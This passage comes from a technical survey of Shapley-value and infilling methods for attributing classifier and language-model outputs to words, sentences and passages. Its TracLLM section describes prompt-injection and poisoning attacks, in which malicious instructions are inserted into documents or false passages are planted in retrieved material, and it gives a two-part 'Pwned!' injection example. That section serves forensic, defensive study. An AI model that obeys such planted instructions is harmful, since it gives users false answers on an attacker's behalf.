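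They argue instead from axioms. One, which they propose themselves, is that a word's credits for all the classes should add up to zero, because evidence for one class is evidence against the others. They say this conflicts with requiring the credits of all the words to add up to the prediction. Shapley values avoid the conflict because they add up to the difference between the prediction and its average. The class probabilities always sum to 1, so these differences add up to zero across classes, and so do each word's Shapley values.

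### A two-word example

Conditional leave-one-out attribution combines two choices, and each can cause a different problem. Suppose the only texts are "San Francisco" and "Los Angeles", and they are equally common. A classifier outputs 1 if the first word is "San" and 0 otherwise, so it ignores the second word. We want to explain its output for "San Francisco".

Under both value functions, v is 1/2 when no words are known and 1 when "San" is known, with or without "Francisco". They differ only when "Francisco" alone is known. A marginal draw takes the first word from either text, so the classifier's input is "Los Francisco" half the time, and v is 1/2. A conditional draw always restores "San", so v is 1.

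| Source of the absent word | Shapley credits for ("San", "Francisco") | Leave-one-out credits |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | (½, 0) | (½, 0) |
| Conditional | (¼, ¼) | (0, 0) |

The Shapley credits are the same as in Janzing and colleagues' example of two features that always equal each other. Leave-one-out attribution measures only what a word contributes when added last. That contribution is 1/2 for "San" in the marginal game, but zero for both words in the conditional game.

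Conditioning therefore gives "Francisco" its credit in the Shapley column, which is the familiar failure of the dummy property. The zeros in the last cell require both conditioning and one-at-a-time removal, since either alone leaves "San" with some credit. Removing words one at a time also gave "prize" and "winner" zero credit in the spam filter that looked for either word, but that was because the filter needed only one of them. This classifier does need "San", and the word gets zero credit because the language model puts it back.

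Conditional leave-one-out attribution never credits a word that the classifier ignores, because replacing that word can't change the output. It therefore avoids the main objection to conditional Shapley values, which is that they can credit ignored words. However, it can give zero credit to a word that the output depends on entirely.

The same thing happens to a lesser degree whenever a word is fairly predictable. Suppose the language model gives the original word a probability of q, and the classifier's average output over the other guesses is m. Then v = q·f(x) + (1 − q)·m, and the fall in probability is

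f(x) − v = (1 − q) · [f(x) − m]

If q is 0.95, the word can't get a credit above 0.05 on this scale, however heavily the classifier relies on it.

Harbecke accepts this consequence. He interprets the credit as the information a word adds to the rest of the text, and a word that a language model can easily guess adds very little. This interpretation is consistent for one word but less satisfactory as an explanation of a whole text. "San" and "Francisco" together raise the output from 1/2 to 1, yet each gets zero credit, so a reader would conclude that neither mattered. Removing the two words as a single phrase would give the phrase its full credit of 1/2, but someone would have to decide which words form a phrase. Pham and colleagues suggest that infilling may be more useful for phrases than for single words.

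### A re-test against plain deletion

Pham and colleagues compared input marginalization with leave-one-out attribution by simple deletion, a baseline Kim and colleagues hadn't included. They trained BERT classifiers on three datasets. The texts in SST-2 and e-SNLI (a version of SNLI in which people marked the important words) average 20 to 24 tokens. In MultiRC, the model reads a paragraph and a question and judges whether a proposed answer is correct, and the texts average 299 tokens.

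The re-test used six metrics, though only the comparison with human annotations covered all three datasets. To save time, it averaged over BERT's ten most likely tokens instead of all tokens with a probability above 10⁻⁵. The resulting credits had an average correlation of only 0.72 with the original method's. The two versions scored about the same on both deletion metrics, but the re-test's results strictly apply only to the ten-token version.

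Two of the metrics remove up to 20% of the tokens in order of credit and measure the area under the output curve. One deletes the tokens, while the other, which Kim and colleagues had used, replaces them with tokens predicted by BERT.

| Area under the curve (lower is better) | Input marginalization | Padding token | Unknown token | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, metric deletes words | 0.473 | 0.437 | 0.446 | 0.424 |
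| SST-2, metric infills words | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.505 | 0.507 |
| e-SNLI, metric deletes words | 0.391 | 0.280 | 0.374 | 0.251 |
| e-SNLI, metric infills words | 0.282 | 0.324 | 0.364 | 0.333 |

Input marginalization scores best when the metric infills words and worst when it deletes them. Attribution by deletion scores best whenever the metric deletes words. Leave-one-out attribution by deletion gives the most credit to the word whose deletion lowers the output most, and the metric deletes that word first, so no other method can do better at the first step. Filling the gaps with RoBERTa instead of BERT gave the same pattern on SST-2, so the bias doesn't depend on one particular language model.

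This is the same circularity as in the earlier experiments with linear models, where each side used its own definition of the correct answer. Pham and colleagues say that it also affects two widely used scores. Comprehensiveness measures how much the model's output falls without the highlighted words, and sufficiency compares the output for the full text with the output for the highlighted words alone. Lopardo and colleagues used both scores to evaluate FRED, and replaced the removed words with the unknown token. For RoBERTa, the version of FRED that inserts this token scored at least as well on both as the version that inserts random words. The results for simpler classifiers were mixed.

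The third and fourth metrics retrain the classifier. ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", deletes the words with the highest credits from every text, trains new classifiers on what remains and measures their accuracy. A larger loss means that the method found more informative words. The other version replaces those words with BERT's guesses instead of deleting them. On SST-2, where the original accuracy was 92.6%, the new classifiers scored as follows:

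| Accuracy after removing the top words (%) | 10% removed | 20% removed | 30% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion credits, words deleted | 74.6 | 68.9 | 67.9 |
| Input marginalization, words deleted | 76.2 | 70.1 | 66.5 |
| Deletion credits, words infilled | 76.8 | 72.0 | 67.6 |
| Input marginalization, words infilled | 77.4 | 71.6 | 67.7 |

Removing random words instead left accuracy between 85% and 90%, so both methods find informative words. The difference between the two methods was statistically significant only in the first column with words deleted (p = 0.037). Six independent comparisons of equally good methods would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about a quarter of the time, so the two methods are nearly tied.

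The fifth metric compares credits with the words or sentences that people marked as important. Deletion had the higher F1 score on every dataset. The difference was small on SST (0.534 against 0.519) and large on MultiRC (0.232 against 0.093). But the MultiRC annotators marked whole sentences, which favours a method that gives credit to many tokens. The MultiRC classifier was also right only 69% of the time, so it may often have relied on different sentences from the ones the annotators marked. Harbecke objects to human annotations in general for this reason, because a correct explanation of a mistaken model should point to words that an expert wouldn't choose.

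For the last metric, Pham and colleagues replaced the weights in the classifier's final layer with random ones. The credits should change a great deal, because the classifier no longer makes the same decisions. On SST-2, a word's credit changed sign 71% of the time with deletion and 62% with input marginalization. On e-SNLI, the figures were 56% and 50%.

One e-SNLI example shows what can go wrong. The first sentence is "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff" and in the second they prepare cars for racing, so the correct label is "contradiction". The words "hot", "air" and "balloons" are each predictable from the other two, just as "San" is from "Francisco". Given the rest of the text, BERT assigns them probabilities of 0.9997, 0.988 and 0.963 respectively. All three had credits near zero, both with the trained classifier and after each of three randomisations.

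BERT's first guess for an absent word was the original word 49% of the time on SST, 59% on e-SNLI and 65% on MultiRC, and these correct guesses had an average probability of at least 0.81. Pham and colleagues infer that a typical correctly guessed word can't get a credit above 0.19.

That limit applies to a fall in probability, which is what OLM measures. The log odds in Kim and colleagues' method behave differently when a classifier is very confident. Suppose the classifier gives 0.999 for the original text and 0 for every other replacement. With q at 0.81, v is also about 0.81, and the log odds fall from 10 to 2, so the word gets a credit of almost 8. For "hot", with q at 0.9997, the credit is less than 0.4. For comparison, "solid" got a credit of about 6 in one of Pham and colleagues' positive reviews. Pham and colleagues' criticism is therefore right about words that BERT predicts with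 near certainty, but too strong for words that it merely guesses well.

Pham and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence that input marginalization is better than deletion. The unbiased tests support this conclusion, but most show the two methods performing similarly, and none shows that deletion correctly identifies what the classifier uses.

### Filling many gaps at once

Deleting one word from a text lowered accuracy only slightly, by 3.5 points on SST, 4.9 on e-SNLI and 1.1 on MultiRC. Replacing the word by infilling lowered it by 2.2, 4.9 and 0.2 points respectively, so infilling had little room to improve on deletion.

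Many explanation methods remove far more than one word. LIME creates random versions of a text with about half the words missing, runs the classifier on them, and fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which words are present. Each word's coefficient in the linear model is its credit. The missing words lowered the classifier's accuracy by 16 to 26 points on the three datasets.

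Pham and colleagues replaced the words LIME removes with BERT's most likely words and tested this on SST-2. They then deleted the words with the most credit and retrained the classifiers. Accuracy fell further with infilling in every comparison, which suggests that the words it credited most were more informative. With the top 10% of words deleted, accuracy was 74.0% with infilling and 75.5% without. With the top 30% deleted, it was 70.8% and 77.5%. However, agreement with human annotations got slightly worse, with F1 falling from 0.568 to 0.557. Training BERT further on film reviews didn't change that.

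Shapley coalitions also leave out half the words on average, so the LIME result is more relevant to Shapley values than the single-word results are. However, nobody in these experiments computed Shapley values with infilled text. Always filling in the most likely word also isn't the same as sampling from the conditional distribution. If BERT gives "good" a probability of 60% and "bad" 40%, the classifier should receive "bad" in 40% of the runs, but with this shortcut it never does. Pham and colleagues justify the shortcut by the high probability of BERT's top guess, but that figure comes only from cases where one word was missing and BERT guessed it correctly.

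Harbecke and Alt thought their method could be combined with SHAP, but warned that the language model's errors might grow as more words are removed. Kim and colleagues had stopped their test at 20% of the tokens for a similar reason. BERT was trained to fill gaps in texts that were mostly complete, so a text with half its words masked is unlike its training data. Infilling can then move the out-of-distribution problem from the classifier to the language model.

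Infilling also takes much more computation. Evaluating 40 coalitions per word means 800 coalitions for a 20-word review. The classifier runs 800 times if a mask token replaces the absent words, but 80,000 times if each coalition has 100 infilled versions. Filling an average of ten gaps per version, one at a time, adds 800,000 runs of BERT. Filling all the gaps at once is faster but ignores how the missing words depend on each other. Suppose both words of "San Francisco" are absent, and "San Francisco" and "Los Angeles" are the only candidates and equally likely. Independent draws then produce "San Angeles" or "Los Francisco" half the time.

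Lopardo and colleagues report that using BERT to fill in absent words made Anchors ten times slower, even on short texts, without significantly improving its explanations. The filled-in sentences often still made no sense.

### LIME-LLM

A newer language model can fill many gaps coherently in a single pass. In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) use Claude Sonnet 4.5 to create only 20 versions of each text for LIME's linear model. For each version they choose which words to keep, and the language model must leave those unchanged and fill in the rest. An earlier method, LLiMe, used a language model's free paraphrases, which can change vocabulary, tone and syntax at once, making it hard to tell which change affected the classifier.

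Ten of the 20 versions are "neutral", meaning the language model must choose words that fit the label the classifier gave. The other ten are "boundary" versions, for which it must choose words that push the text towards a different label, and the prompt forbids synonyms for important words. The linear model gives more weight to versions that resemble the original in wording and meaning.

These instructions make the texts fluent, but they also keep LIME-LLM from estimating conditional values. If people complete "The film was" with praise 80% of the time, a conditional method should too, while LIME-LLM aims for an even split between the two labels. Like FRED when it replaces words with ones of opposite sentiment, LIME-LLM measures how much a word could affect the output if someone chose its replacement to change that output.

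Mihaila and colleagues tested BERT classifiers on 50 texts from each of three datasets: SST-2, ungrammatical sentences from CoLA, and hateful or offensive posts from HateXplain. They used only texts the classifier had labelled correctly. Their main score is the chance that a word people marked as important gets a higher credit than an unmarked word, so random credits would score 0.5.

| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
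|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

Mihaila and colleagues report gains over LIME of 34%, 87% and 135%. The last two are misleading, because LIME scored far below chance on those datasets. Reversing LIME's ranking would give 0.664 on HateXplain and 0.745 on CoLA, beating LIME-LLM on both. Something systematic must have reversed the ranking. The paper attributes LIME's failure to broken texts carrying no signal, but that would give a score near 0.5. The gains over SHAP, of 29%, 20% and 10%, are a better guide. On a second score, which depends more on getting the top few words right, SHAP beat LIME-LLM on SST-2 by 0.455 to 0.425.

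The test avoids the bias of deletion metrics because it scores credits without removing any words. But it measures agreement with people, and the language model that fills the gaps can already predict which words people find important. LIME-LLM uses this by preferring to mask words that probably matter, such as strong sentiment words, and by prompting the language model to change the label. It could score well partly because Claude can identify an insult, even if the classifier had relied on something else. Repeating Pham and colleagues' experiment with a randomised classifier would help to check this, because credits that still matched the human annotations couldn't be describing the classifier.

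The annotations may also not have been fully independent. According to the main text, two people labelled the SST-2 and CoLA test sets independently, but according to an appendix, two people verified rationales that a language model had produced. If the appendix is right, the standard for evaluation on those two datasets came partly from a language model as well. HateXplain has its own human annotations, so the result there is more reliable.

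The method is at least practical for occasional use. It took one call to Claude per explanation and 58 minutes for all 150 texts, or about 23 seconds each. LLiMe needed 3,550 calls and 11 hours.

### Whose language the guesses represent

Conditional values require the distribution of the texts themselves, and every infilling method replaces it with a language model's probabilities. BERT learned its probabilities mainly from Wikipedia and books. Film reviewers write differently, and Kim and colleagues found that this affects the credits. With the original BERT, "film" and "movie" got credits of 0.256 and 0.631 in examples from SST-2. After they trained BERT further on film reviews, the credits fell to 0.007 and 0.321, although the classifier had not changed.

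Kim and colleagues see this as an improvement, and expect better language models to give more accurate explanations. They are right if the aim is to estimate conditional values for film reviews. But part of the change may come from BERT learning that reviewers write "film" a lot. A model that guesses better restores the original word more often, which reduces that word's credit by the formula above. Pham and colleagues point out that even with a perfect language model, highly predictable words would get almost no credit.

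Harbecke notes that the substitution works only if all the data are supposed to be grammatical. CoLA doesn't meet this condition because many of its sentences contain deliberate errors. In the acceptable sentence "They can sing", a language model replaces any one word with another that fits, so the sentence stays acceptable and no word gets much credit for making it so. If the replacements followed CoLA's own distribution, some would break the grammar, and the words that keep the sentence grammatical would get credit. This may be one reason OLM agreed least with other methods on CoLA.

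Safety training can distort the distribution too. LLiMe failed to produce valid explanations for 86% of the HateXplain posts but none of the SST-2 reviews, and Mihaila and colleagues suspect that safety filters blocked the paraphrases. If a language model avoids slurs, its replacements can't test how a classifier reacts to the slurs people post. Filters that only make replacements milder would be harder to notice, because the method would still return credits.

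LIME-LLM's scores also depended on the language model. On SST-2, the score was 0.681 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.682 with Gemini 3 Flash, but 0.578 with GPT-4.1. On HateXplain, it ranged from 0.550 to 0.659. An auditor who reports infilling credits therefore needs to name the language model and describe its training text. The best match for a deployed classifier is probably a language model trained further on the texts the classifier receives in use, which may differ from the classifier's training data. Harbecke suggests using several well-fitting language models for a single explanation. Showing how far their credits differ would be more informative than averaging them, since the average would hide how much of a word's credit depends on the language model.

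## Attributing a large language model's output to words and spans

LIME-LLM used a large language model to fill gaps in texts for a smaller classifier. Often people want to explain the large language model itself. It reads a prompt, which may contain instructions, a question and pages of retrieved documents, and writes an answer. Shapley's formula divides a number, so the analyst must first choose a number to represent the answer.

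### Turning an answer into a number

If the model reveals its probabilities, the analyst can keep the original answer fixed and measure how probable it is under each incomplete prompt. Language models write one token at a time, so for a prompt x and an answer with tokens y₁, …, y_m,

log p(y | x) = Σ over t of log p(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1})

Because Shapley values are additive, a prompt word's credit for the whole answer is the sum of its credits for the answer's tokens. Later tokens often add little, because they are predictable from the start of the answer. In the answer "San Francisco", "Francisco" is almost certain after "San", whatever the prompt contains, so nearly all the prompt word's credit comes from "San".

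Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues (2023), in *TextGenSHAP*, wanted to cover any answer the model might give, without listing the answers in advance. They let each incomplete prompt produce its own answer, and credit a piece of the prompt, i, for an answer y with the average over coalitions of

max(0, p(y | S ∪ {i}) − p(y | S))

The idea comes from voting theory, where an extra vote in favour never defeats a motion. In a prompt, however, an extra passage can make an answer less likely, and this formula leaves out such decreases. Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.1 with no passages, 0.9 with passage A, 0.1 with passage B and 0.5 with both. The ordinary Shapley values are 0.6 for A and −0.2 for B, which sum to the actual rise of 0.4. The formula above gives B zero, so the credits sum to 0.6 and do not show that B made the answer less likely.

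Companies often don't release these probabilities. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) therefore has the model answer each incomplete prompt and compares that answer with the answer to the full prompt. In the paper's experiment, GPT-4.1-mini named the most likely disease from a list of a patient's symptoms, and each symptom was a player. A second model converted both answers into lists of numbers, and v(S) was the cosine similarity between the two lists. TokenSHAP (Goldshmidt and Horovicz, 2024) uses the same kind of similarity but treats single tokens as players.

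Scoring answers by their similarity to the original works with any model, but it is a crude measure. The original answer always scores 1, however unsure the model was. The score also shows how much an answer changed, but not in what way. "The patient probably has malaria" may score as very similar to "The patient probably doesn't have malaria", since the two share a topic and nearly all their words.

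### When the same prompt gives different answers

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so asking twice can produce two different answers. Naudot and colleagues worked out what this does to Shapley's axioms. With two symptoms, fever and rash, the Shapley values are

fever: ½[v(fever) − v(∅)] + ½[v(both) − v(rash)]

rash: ½[v(rash) − v(∅)] + ½[v(both) − v(fever)]

When we add these, v(fever) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it should cancel. But if the model writes a new answer each time, v(fever) might be 0.7 in the first line and 0.5 in the second, which leaves an extra 0.1 in the total. The credits no longer add up to v(both) − v(∅), so efficiency fails.

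Caching fixes this by storing the first answer to each incomplete prompt and reusing it whenever the formula needs that coalition again. This gives v one value per coalition, so all the axioms hold, and it requires fewer calls to the model. However, Naudot and colleagues note that caching may make users think the model is less random than it is.

They also show that symmetry and the null player property hold even without caching, but the null player property covers a symptom only if adding it never changes the observed value. Suppose the prompt includes a room number that has no effect on the model's answers. The answers to the prompts with and without it are still sampled separately, so their values differ by chance and the room number gets some credit. Caching doesn't prevent this, because the two prompts are different coalitions with separate stored answers. Caching makes the credits add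 up, but to make them accurate the analyst needs to average several answers per coalition. Storing the average would keep efficiency as well.

Naudot and colleagues also tried a method that requires less computation but violates efficiency and symmetry. It computes Shapley values within a window of three neighbouring symptoms and keeps all the others in the prompt. On prompts with four to ten symptoms, its results resembled those of the full calculation more consistently than leave-one-out attribution did, but less consistently than the cached version.

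### Leaving out part of a prompt

Most methods for prompts use removal rules developed for classifiers. Enouen and colleagues replace absent tokens with the padding token, which gives a baseline value function. *SyntaxShap* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024) hides absent words from the attention mechanism. This is also closest to a baseline value function, since the method runs the model once per coalition and doesn't sample replacement words.

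SyntaxShap explains a model's prediction of the next word. It tries to avoid the most broken fragments by using the sentence's grammatical tree, which has the main verb at the top and the words that depend on it below. A coalition may include words from one level only if it also includes every word from the levels above. This rule preserves the sentence's main structure but excludes most of the orders in Shapley's average, so the credits no longer satisfy efficiency.

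To test the credits, Amara and colleagues kept the half of the words with the highest credit and measured how much the probabilities of the most likely next words changed. For Mistral 7B, SyntaxShap did best, and ordinary sampled Shapley values did worse than random credits on all three datasets (0.684 against 0.574 on one, where lower is better). The metric bias that Pham and colleagues found with classifiers may partly explain this result. The code for the sampled Shapley values came from Captum, which by default replaces each removed word with a placeholder, while the main test hid words from attention.

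Amara and colleagues also repeated the test with random tokens in the gaps. The scores hardly changed for Mistral 7B and got slightly worse for the much smaller GPT-2, and the ranking of the methods stayed the same. Averaging over many random tokens would give a kind of marginal value in which rare words are as likely as common ones. But the researchers changed how the gaps were filled only when scoring the credits, so the test can't measure how much the credits themselves depend on that choice.

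Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, defend baseline values for financial text and choose the replacements by hand. They explain how FinBERT, a sentiment model for financial language, scores "The company reported strong earnings for this quarter". Their baseline is "The company reported financial statement for this year", which drops "strong" and replaces "earnings" with "financial statement" and "quarter" with "year". FinBERT scores the original sentence 0.94 and the baseline −0.04. The credits are 0.95 for "strong", 0.05 for "earnings" and −0.02 for "for this quarter".

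Every coalition is a blend of two similar sentences, so the text stays nearly grammatical. Chen and Guo prove that if a phrase never scores lower than its replacement, whatever the other words are, its credit can't be negative, because each of its contributions compares it with that one replacement. Conditional values lack this guarantee, as the example of the model 100x + y showed. Somebody has to write the neutral version, however, and the credits depend on it, as with any baseline.

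Deleting part of a phrase can change its meaning. In *TabSHAP*, Chaudhary, Agarwal and Alladi (2026) study language models that classify table rows written out as text. If a method deletes the token "5" from "Age: 50", the prompt reads "Age: 0", which describes a newborn rather than someone whose age is missing. The new text is grammatical, so a test for broken language wouldn't detect the problem. TabSHAP therefore removes the whole field, name and value together.

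Removing a whole field brings deletion closer to a conditional value function. Suppose f(x) is the probability that the model gives to an answer y. If the model's probabilities were fully consistent with each other, the law of total probability would give

p(y | x_S) = Σ over x_rest of p(x_rest | x_S) · p(y | x_S, x_rest)

The right-hand side is the conditional value function, so a perfectly consistent model would compute it in a single run on the shorter prompt, with no need to fill in the missing fields.

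This works only if the model treats a missing field as unknown. A census row without an age suggests that the age is unknown, because everybody has one. But in the llmSHAP prompt, a patient "is showing the following symptom(s)", so leaving out the rash suggests that the patient doesn't have one. The value function is then closer to a baseline that compares the patient with a healthier one. Deletion can therefore lead to different value functions depending on the surrounding wording.

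### Words, sentences and passages as players

A player can be a token, a word, a phrase, a sentence or a whole retrieved passage. Larger players reduce the number of coalitions, and removing them often leaves more natural text. For example, search systems routinely give a model different numbers of passages, so a prompt with 49 passages is as ordinary as one with 50. But a sentence that begins "She also" loses its meaning without the one before it, and cutting a document into fixed-length blocks can split sentences.

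The Owen value, a 1977 extension of the Shapley value, gives credit to small units while splitting only one group of them at a time. The analyst first sorts the players into groups, such as the sentences of each passage. The average then includes only the orders in which each group's members arrive one after another, so while the sentences of one passage arrive, every other passage is either complete or absent.

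Suppose a model has to work out that Alice is taller than Charlie. One passage says "Alice is taller than Bob". A second passage has two sentences, "Bob is taller than Charlie" and "Charlie is shorter than Bob". The model gives the right answer if it has the first passage and at least one sentence from the second.

| | Shapley value | Owen value |
|---|---|---|
| Alice is taller than Bob | 2/3 | 1/2 |
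| Bob is taller than Charlie | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| Charlie is shorter than Bob | 1/6 | 1/4 |

With ordinary Shapley values, the second passage loses credit because it repeats itself. The Owen value first treats the passages as the players and gives each half the credit, then divides each half among that passage's sentences. This avoids the problem that arose when an analyst added a copy of a feature, as long as both copies are in the same group.

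TextGenSHAP uses a hierarchy of passages, sentences and words, and examines words only in the passages that matter. For one question with ten documents and 100 random orders, computing ordinary Shapley values for tokens took 12 to 20 hours on one GPU. The hierarchy, together with a shortcut that checks whether the model is repeating an earlier answer, reduced this to about an hour.

Enouen and colleagues then used the credits to reorder search results. On Natural Questions, a set of questions with answers in Wikipedia, this raised a measure of how early relevant passages appear from 84.2 to 88.5. Using the model's attention weights instead gave 88.4. On a second dataset, MIRACL, the Shapley credits lowered the score from 80.2 to 77.3, but raised it when another language model's answers determined which passages counted as relevant. The credits can therefore help a search engine, but this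 doesn't show that they describe the model correctly.

Several popular methods produce scores that aren't quite Shapley values. *ContextCite* (2024) fits a linear model as LIME does, but it hides random sets of sentences instead of words and predicts how probable the original answer remains. It assumes that most sentences are irrelevant, so it needs few runs of the language model. In its tests on answers by Llama-3-8B, a sentence counted as relevant if removing it alone changed a statement's probability by at least a factor of two. This criterion would miss a fact that the text repeats. According to *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), such linear models often predict the effects of removal well, but the analyst has to fit a new one for every example.

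If the random sets include each sentence half the time and there is no penalty on the coefficients, a sentence's best coefficient is the average of v with the sentence minus the average without it. Each coalition without the sentence pairs with one that adds it, so this difference equals the sentence's average contribution with every coalition counted equally, which is called the Banzhaf value. With 50 sentences, nearly all coalitions contain between 15 and 35 of them, so those sizes get nearly all the weight, whereas Shapley's formula gives every coalition size the same total weight.

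Despite its name, TabSHAP also estimates something close to the Banzhaf value. It then subtracts the lowest score from every score and rescales the results to sum to 1. The field with the lowest score therefore always gets zero, even if the model relies on it, and a field that the model ignores can get positive credit if another field had a negative score.

### Tracing an answer to its source

Larger players, such as passages, are useful for investigating attacks in which someone plants text to make a model give a false answer. In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) look for the passages responsible. They keep the false answer fixed and define v(S) as its probability when the prompt contains only the passages in S.

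To find five passages among 200, TracLLM scores groups of passages, keeps the five highest-scoring groups, splits each in half and repeats until each group is a single passage. A passage that completes a chain of reasoning matters only in orders where the rest of the chain comes earlier, so TracLLM can average just the largest fifth of a passage's contributions instead of all of them. The resulting scores aren't Shapley values and don't add up to the answer's probability, but they are better suited to finding every passage responsible for the answer.

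In one test, Wang and colleagues inserted the same malicious instruction five times into long documents from MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require several facts to answer. In another, they planted five false passages in the material that a system searched to answer questions from the Natural Questions dataset. The table shows what share of the passages each method picked were malicious, and how long each method took with Llama-3.1-8B.

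| Method | Inserted instructions | Seconds | Planted passages | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each passage on its own | 0.94 | 4 | 0.87 | 2 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192 | 0.24 | 33 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.68 | 456 | 0.82 | 152 |
| ContextCite | 0.72 | 411 | 0.83 | 180 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 404 | 0.89 | 144 |

Removing one copy of the instruction leaves four others, so leave-one-out attribution fails for the same reason it gave no credit to "prize" or "winner" in the spam filter.

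Much of the shortfall in the Shapley result probably comes from taking too few samples, so it is little evidence against Shapley values themselves. To keep the running times similar, Wang and colleagues used only five random orders for the inserted instructions and ten for the planted passages. If any one copy is enough to produce the false answer, each order gives all the credit to the copy that comes first. Five orders would then credit 5 × (1 − 0.8⁵), or about 3.4, of the five copies on average. That is 67%, close to the measured 68%. With ten orders the calculation gives 89%, against a measured 82%.

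The method in the first row, which gives the model one passage at a time and measures the probability of the false answer, matched TracLLM on the inserted instructions and came close on the planted passages, in about a hundredth of the time. The method works on these attacks because each malicious text is effective on its own. It would fail if one text said that Bob's favourite phrase is "Pwned!" and another told the model to output Bob's favourite phrase, since that attack needs both texts.

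### An audit of simulated shoppers

Market researchers have begun asking language models which product they would choose, instead of surveying people. In *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, Mohammadi (2024) uses Shapley values to check what these choices depend on. In the main example, Flight A costs $200 and takes 5 hours, Flight B costs $350 and takes 2 hours, and the model must answer "A" or "B". The current version of the study tests four open-weight models on flights, hotels and smartphones.

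A model's answers can depend on details no customer would notice. Inserting four invisible characters after the question raised the probability from 0.438 to 0.531 that Meta's Muse Glimmer would choose the cheaper flight. For Gemma 4 12B, inserting five blank lines lowered the same probability from 0.915 to 0.593.

Mohammadi then divides the log odds of answering "A" among the 49 pieces of the prompt, most of them single words. An underscore replaces each absent word, so this is a baseline value function whose reference is a prompt of underscores. The two prices and two travel times together received 11.2% of Muse Glimmer's credit, counting positive and negative credits alike. Across the sixteen versions of the flight question, the models' median shares ranged from 8.6% to 37.7%.

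It would be easy to conclude that the models hardly look at the prices. But when one flight was at least as good on both counts and better on one, all four models chose it every time, with a probability above 0.9. Mohammadi therefore reports two further numbers beside each Shapley value: the effect of adding the piece alone to the prompt of underscores, and the score that the complete prompt loses without it. For Muse Glimmer, positive numbers favour Flight A:

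| Piece of the prompt | Shapley value | Added alone | Lost on removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| "$200" (Flight A) | 0.19 | 0.25 | 1.88 |
| "5 hours" (Flight A) | −0.20 | 0.25 | −1.94 |
| "$350" (Flight B) | −0.03 | −0.25 | 1.50 |
| "2 hours" (Flight B) | −0.37 | 0.06 | −2.31 |
| "B." (in the instruction) | −1.30 | −4.94 | −2.00 |

Removing "$200" from the complete question changes the score by 1.88, about ten times its Shapley value of 0.19. A price means little unless the prompt also includes what is being priced and what the model should answer. Suppose a word has an effect only when k particular other words are present. It comes after all of them in 1/(k + 1) of the possible orders, so its Shapley value is its full effect divided by k + 1. With nine such other words, an effect of 1.88 would give a Shapley value of 0.19. The real interactions are surely more complicated, but this shows how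 a word that strongly affects the score in the actual prompt can have a small Shapley value.

The instruction's "B.", by contrast, changes the score by −4.94 in a prompt of underscores, more than twice its effect in the complete prompt, because it is almost the only clue there to what the answer should be. Much of its credit therefore comes from prompts that researchers would not send.

The share of credit also depends on the choice of players. For another model, Qwen 3.8 27B, the prices and travel times had a median share of 19.1% with 49 players. Grouping each value with its neighbouring words, for ten players in all, raised their share to 40.8%. Keeping the four values separate and merging everything else into a fifth player raised it to 64.7%. A reported share therefore means little without a list of the players.

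In Mohammadi's second analysis, the players are ten small edits, such as changing "Flight" to "Option", and a $150 change in one price, so every coalition is a complete question that a researcher might have written. For Qwen and Muse Glimmer, the ten edits together received more credit than the price change in half of the sixteen flight questions. For the two Gemma models, the price change received more credit in three-quarters of the questions. This is better evidence that wording competes with price, because it doesn't depend on how a model reacts to rows of underscores.

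### Whether these models are used to broken text

Large language models train on enormous amounts of text, including search queries, lists, typing errors and forms with blanks, so a prompt with missing words may differ less from their training data than it did for BERT classifiers trained on one dataset. Random tokens had only a small effect on Mistral 7B's scores, which is weak evidence for this.

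Mohammadi found that invisible characters can change which flight a model picks, so replacing half the words with underscores could easily have effects unrelated to the lost information. Sridhar and colleagues also found that hiding words shifted Llama-3.1-8B towards certain answers in medical exams. When Mohammadi tried other replacements with Qwen, including random tokens and deletion, and other scales for the score, the median share for prices and travel times stayed between 16.4% and 24.6%. But a stable total for four pieces doesn't show that each word's credit is stable, or that any of the replacements resembles the model's training text.

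Familiarity wouldn't be enough, because an altered prompt can be ordinary text and still state something false instead of leaving a fact unknown, as "Age: 0" did.

Neither Mohammadi nor Amara and colleagues compared marginal with conditional Shapley values, so their experiments don't show how much that choice matters for prompts. The written-out tables in TabSHAP would be a good way to test this, because an analyst could fill each missing field either from a random row or from rows that match the known fields. Both methods would produce fluent text, but in the hospital example the random rows would sometimes produce "sex:male pregnant:yes", which describes a patient who doesn't exist.
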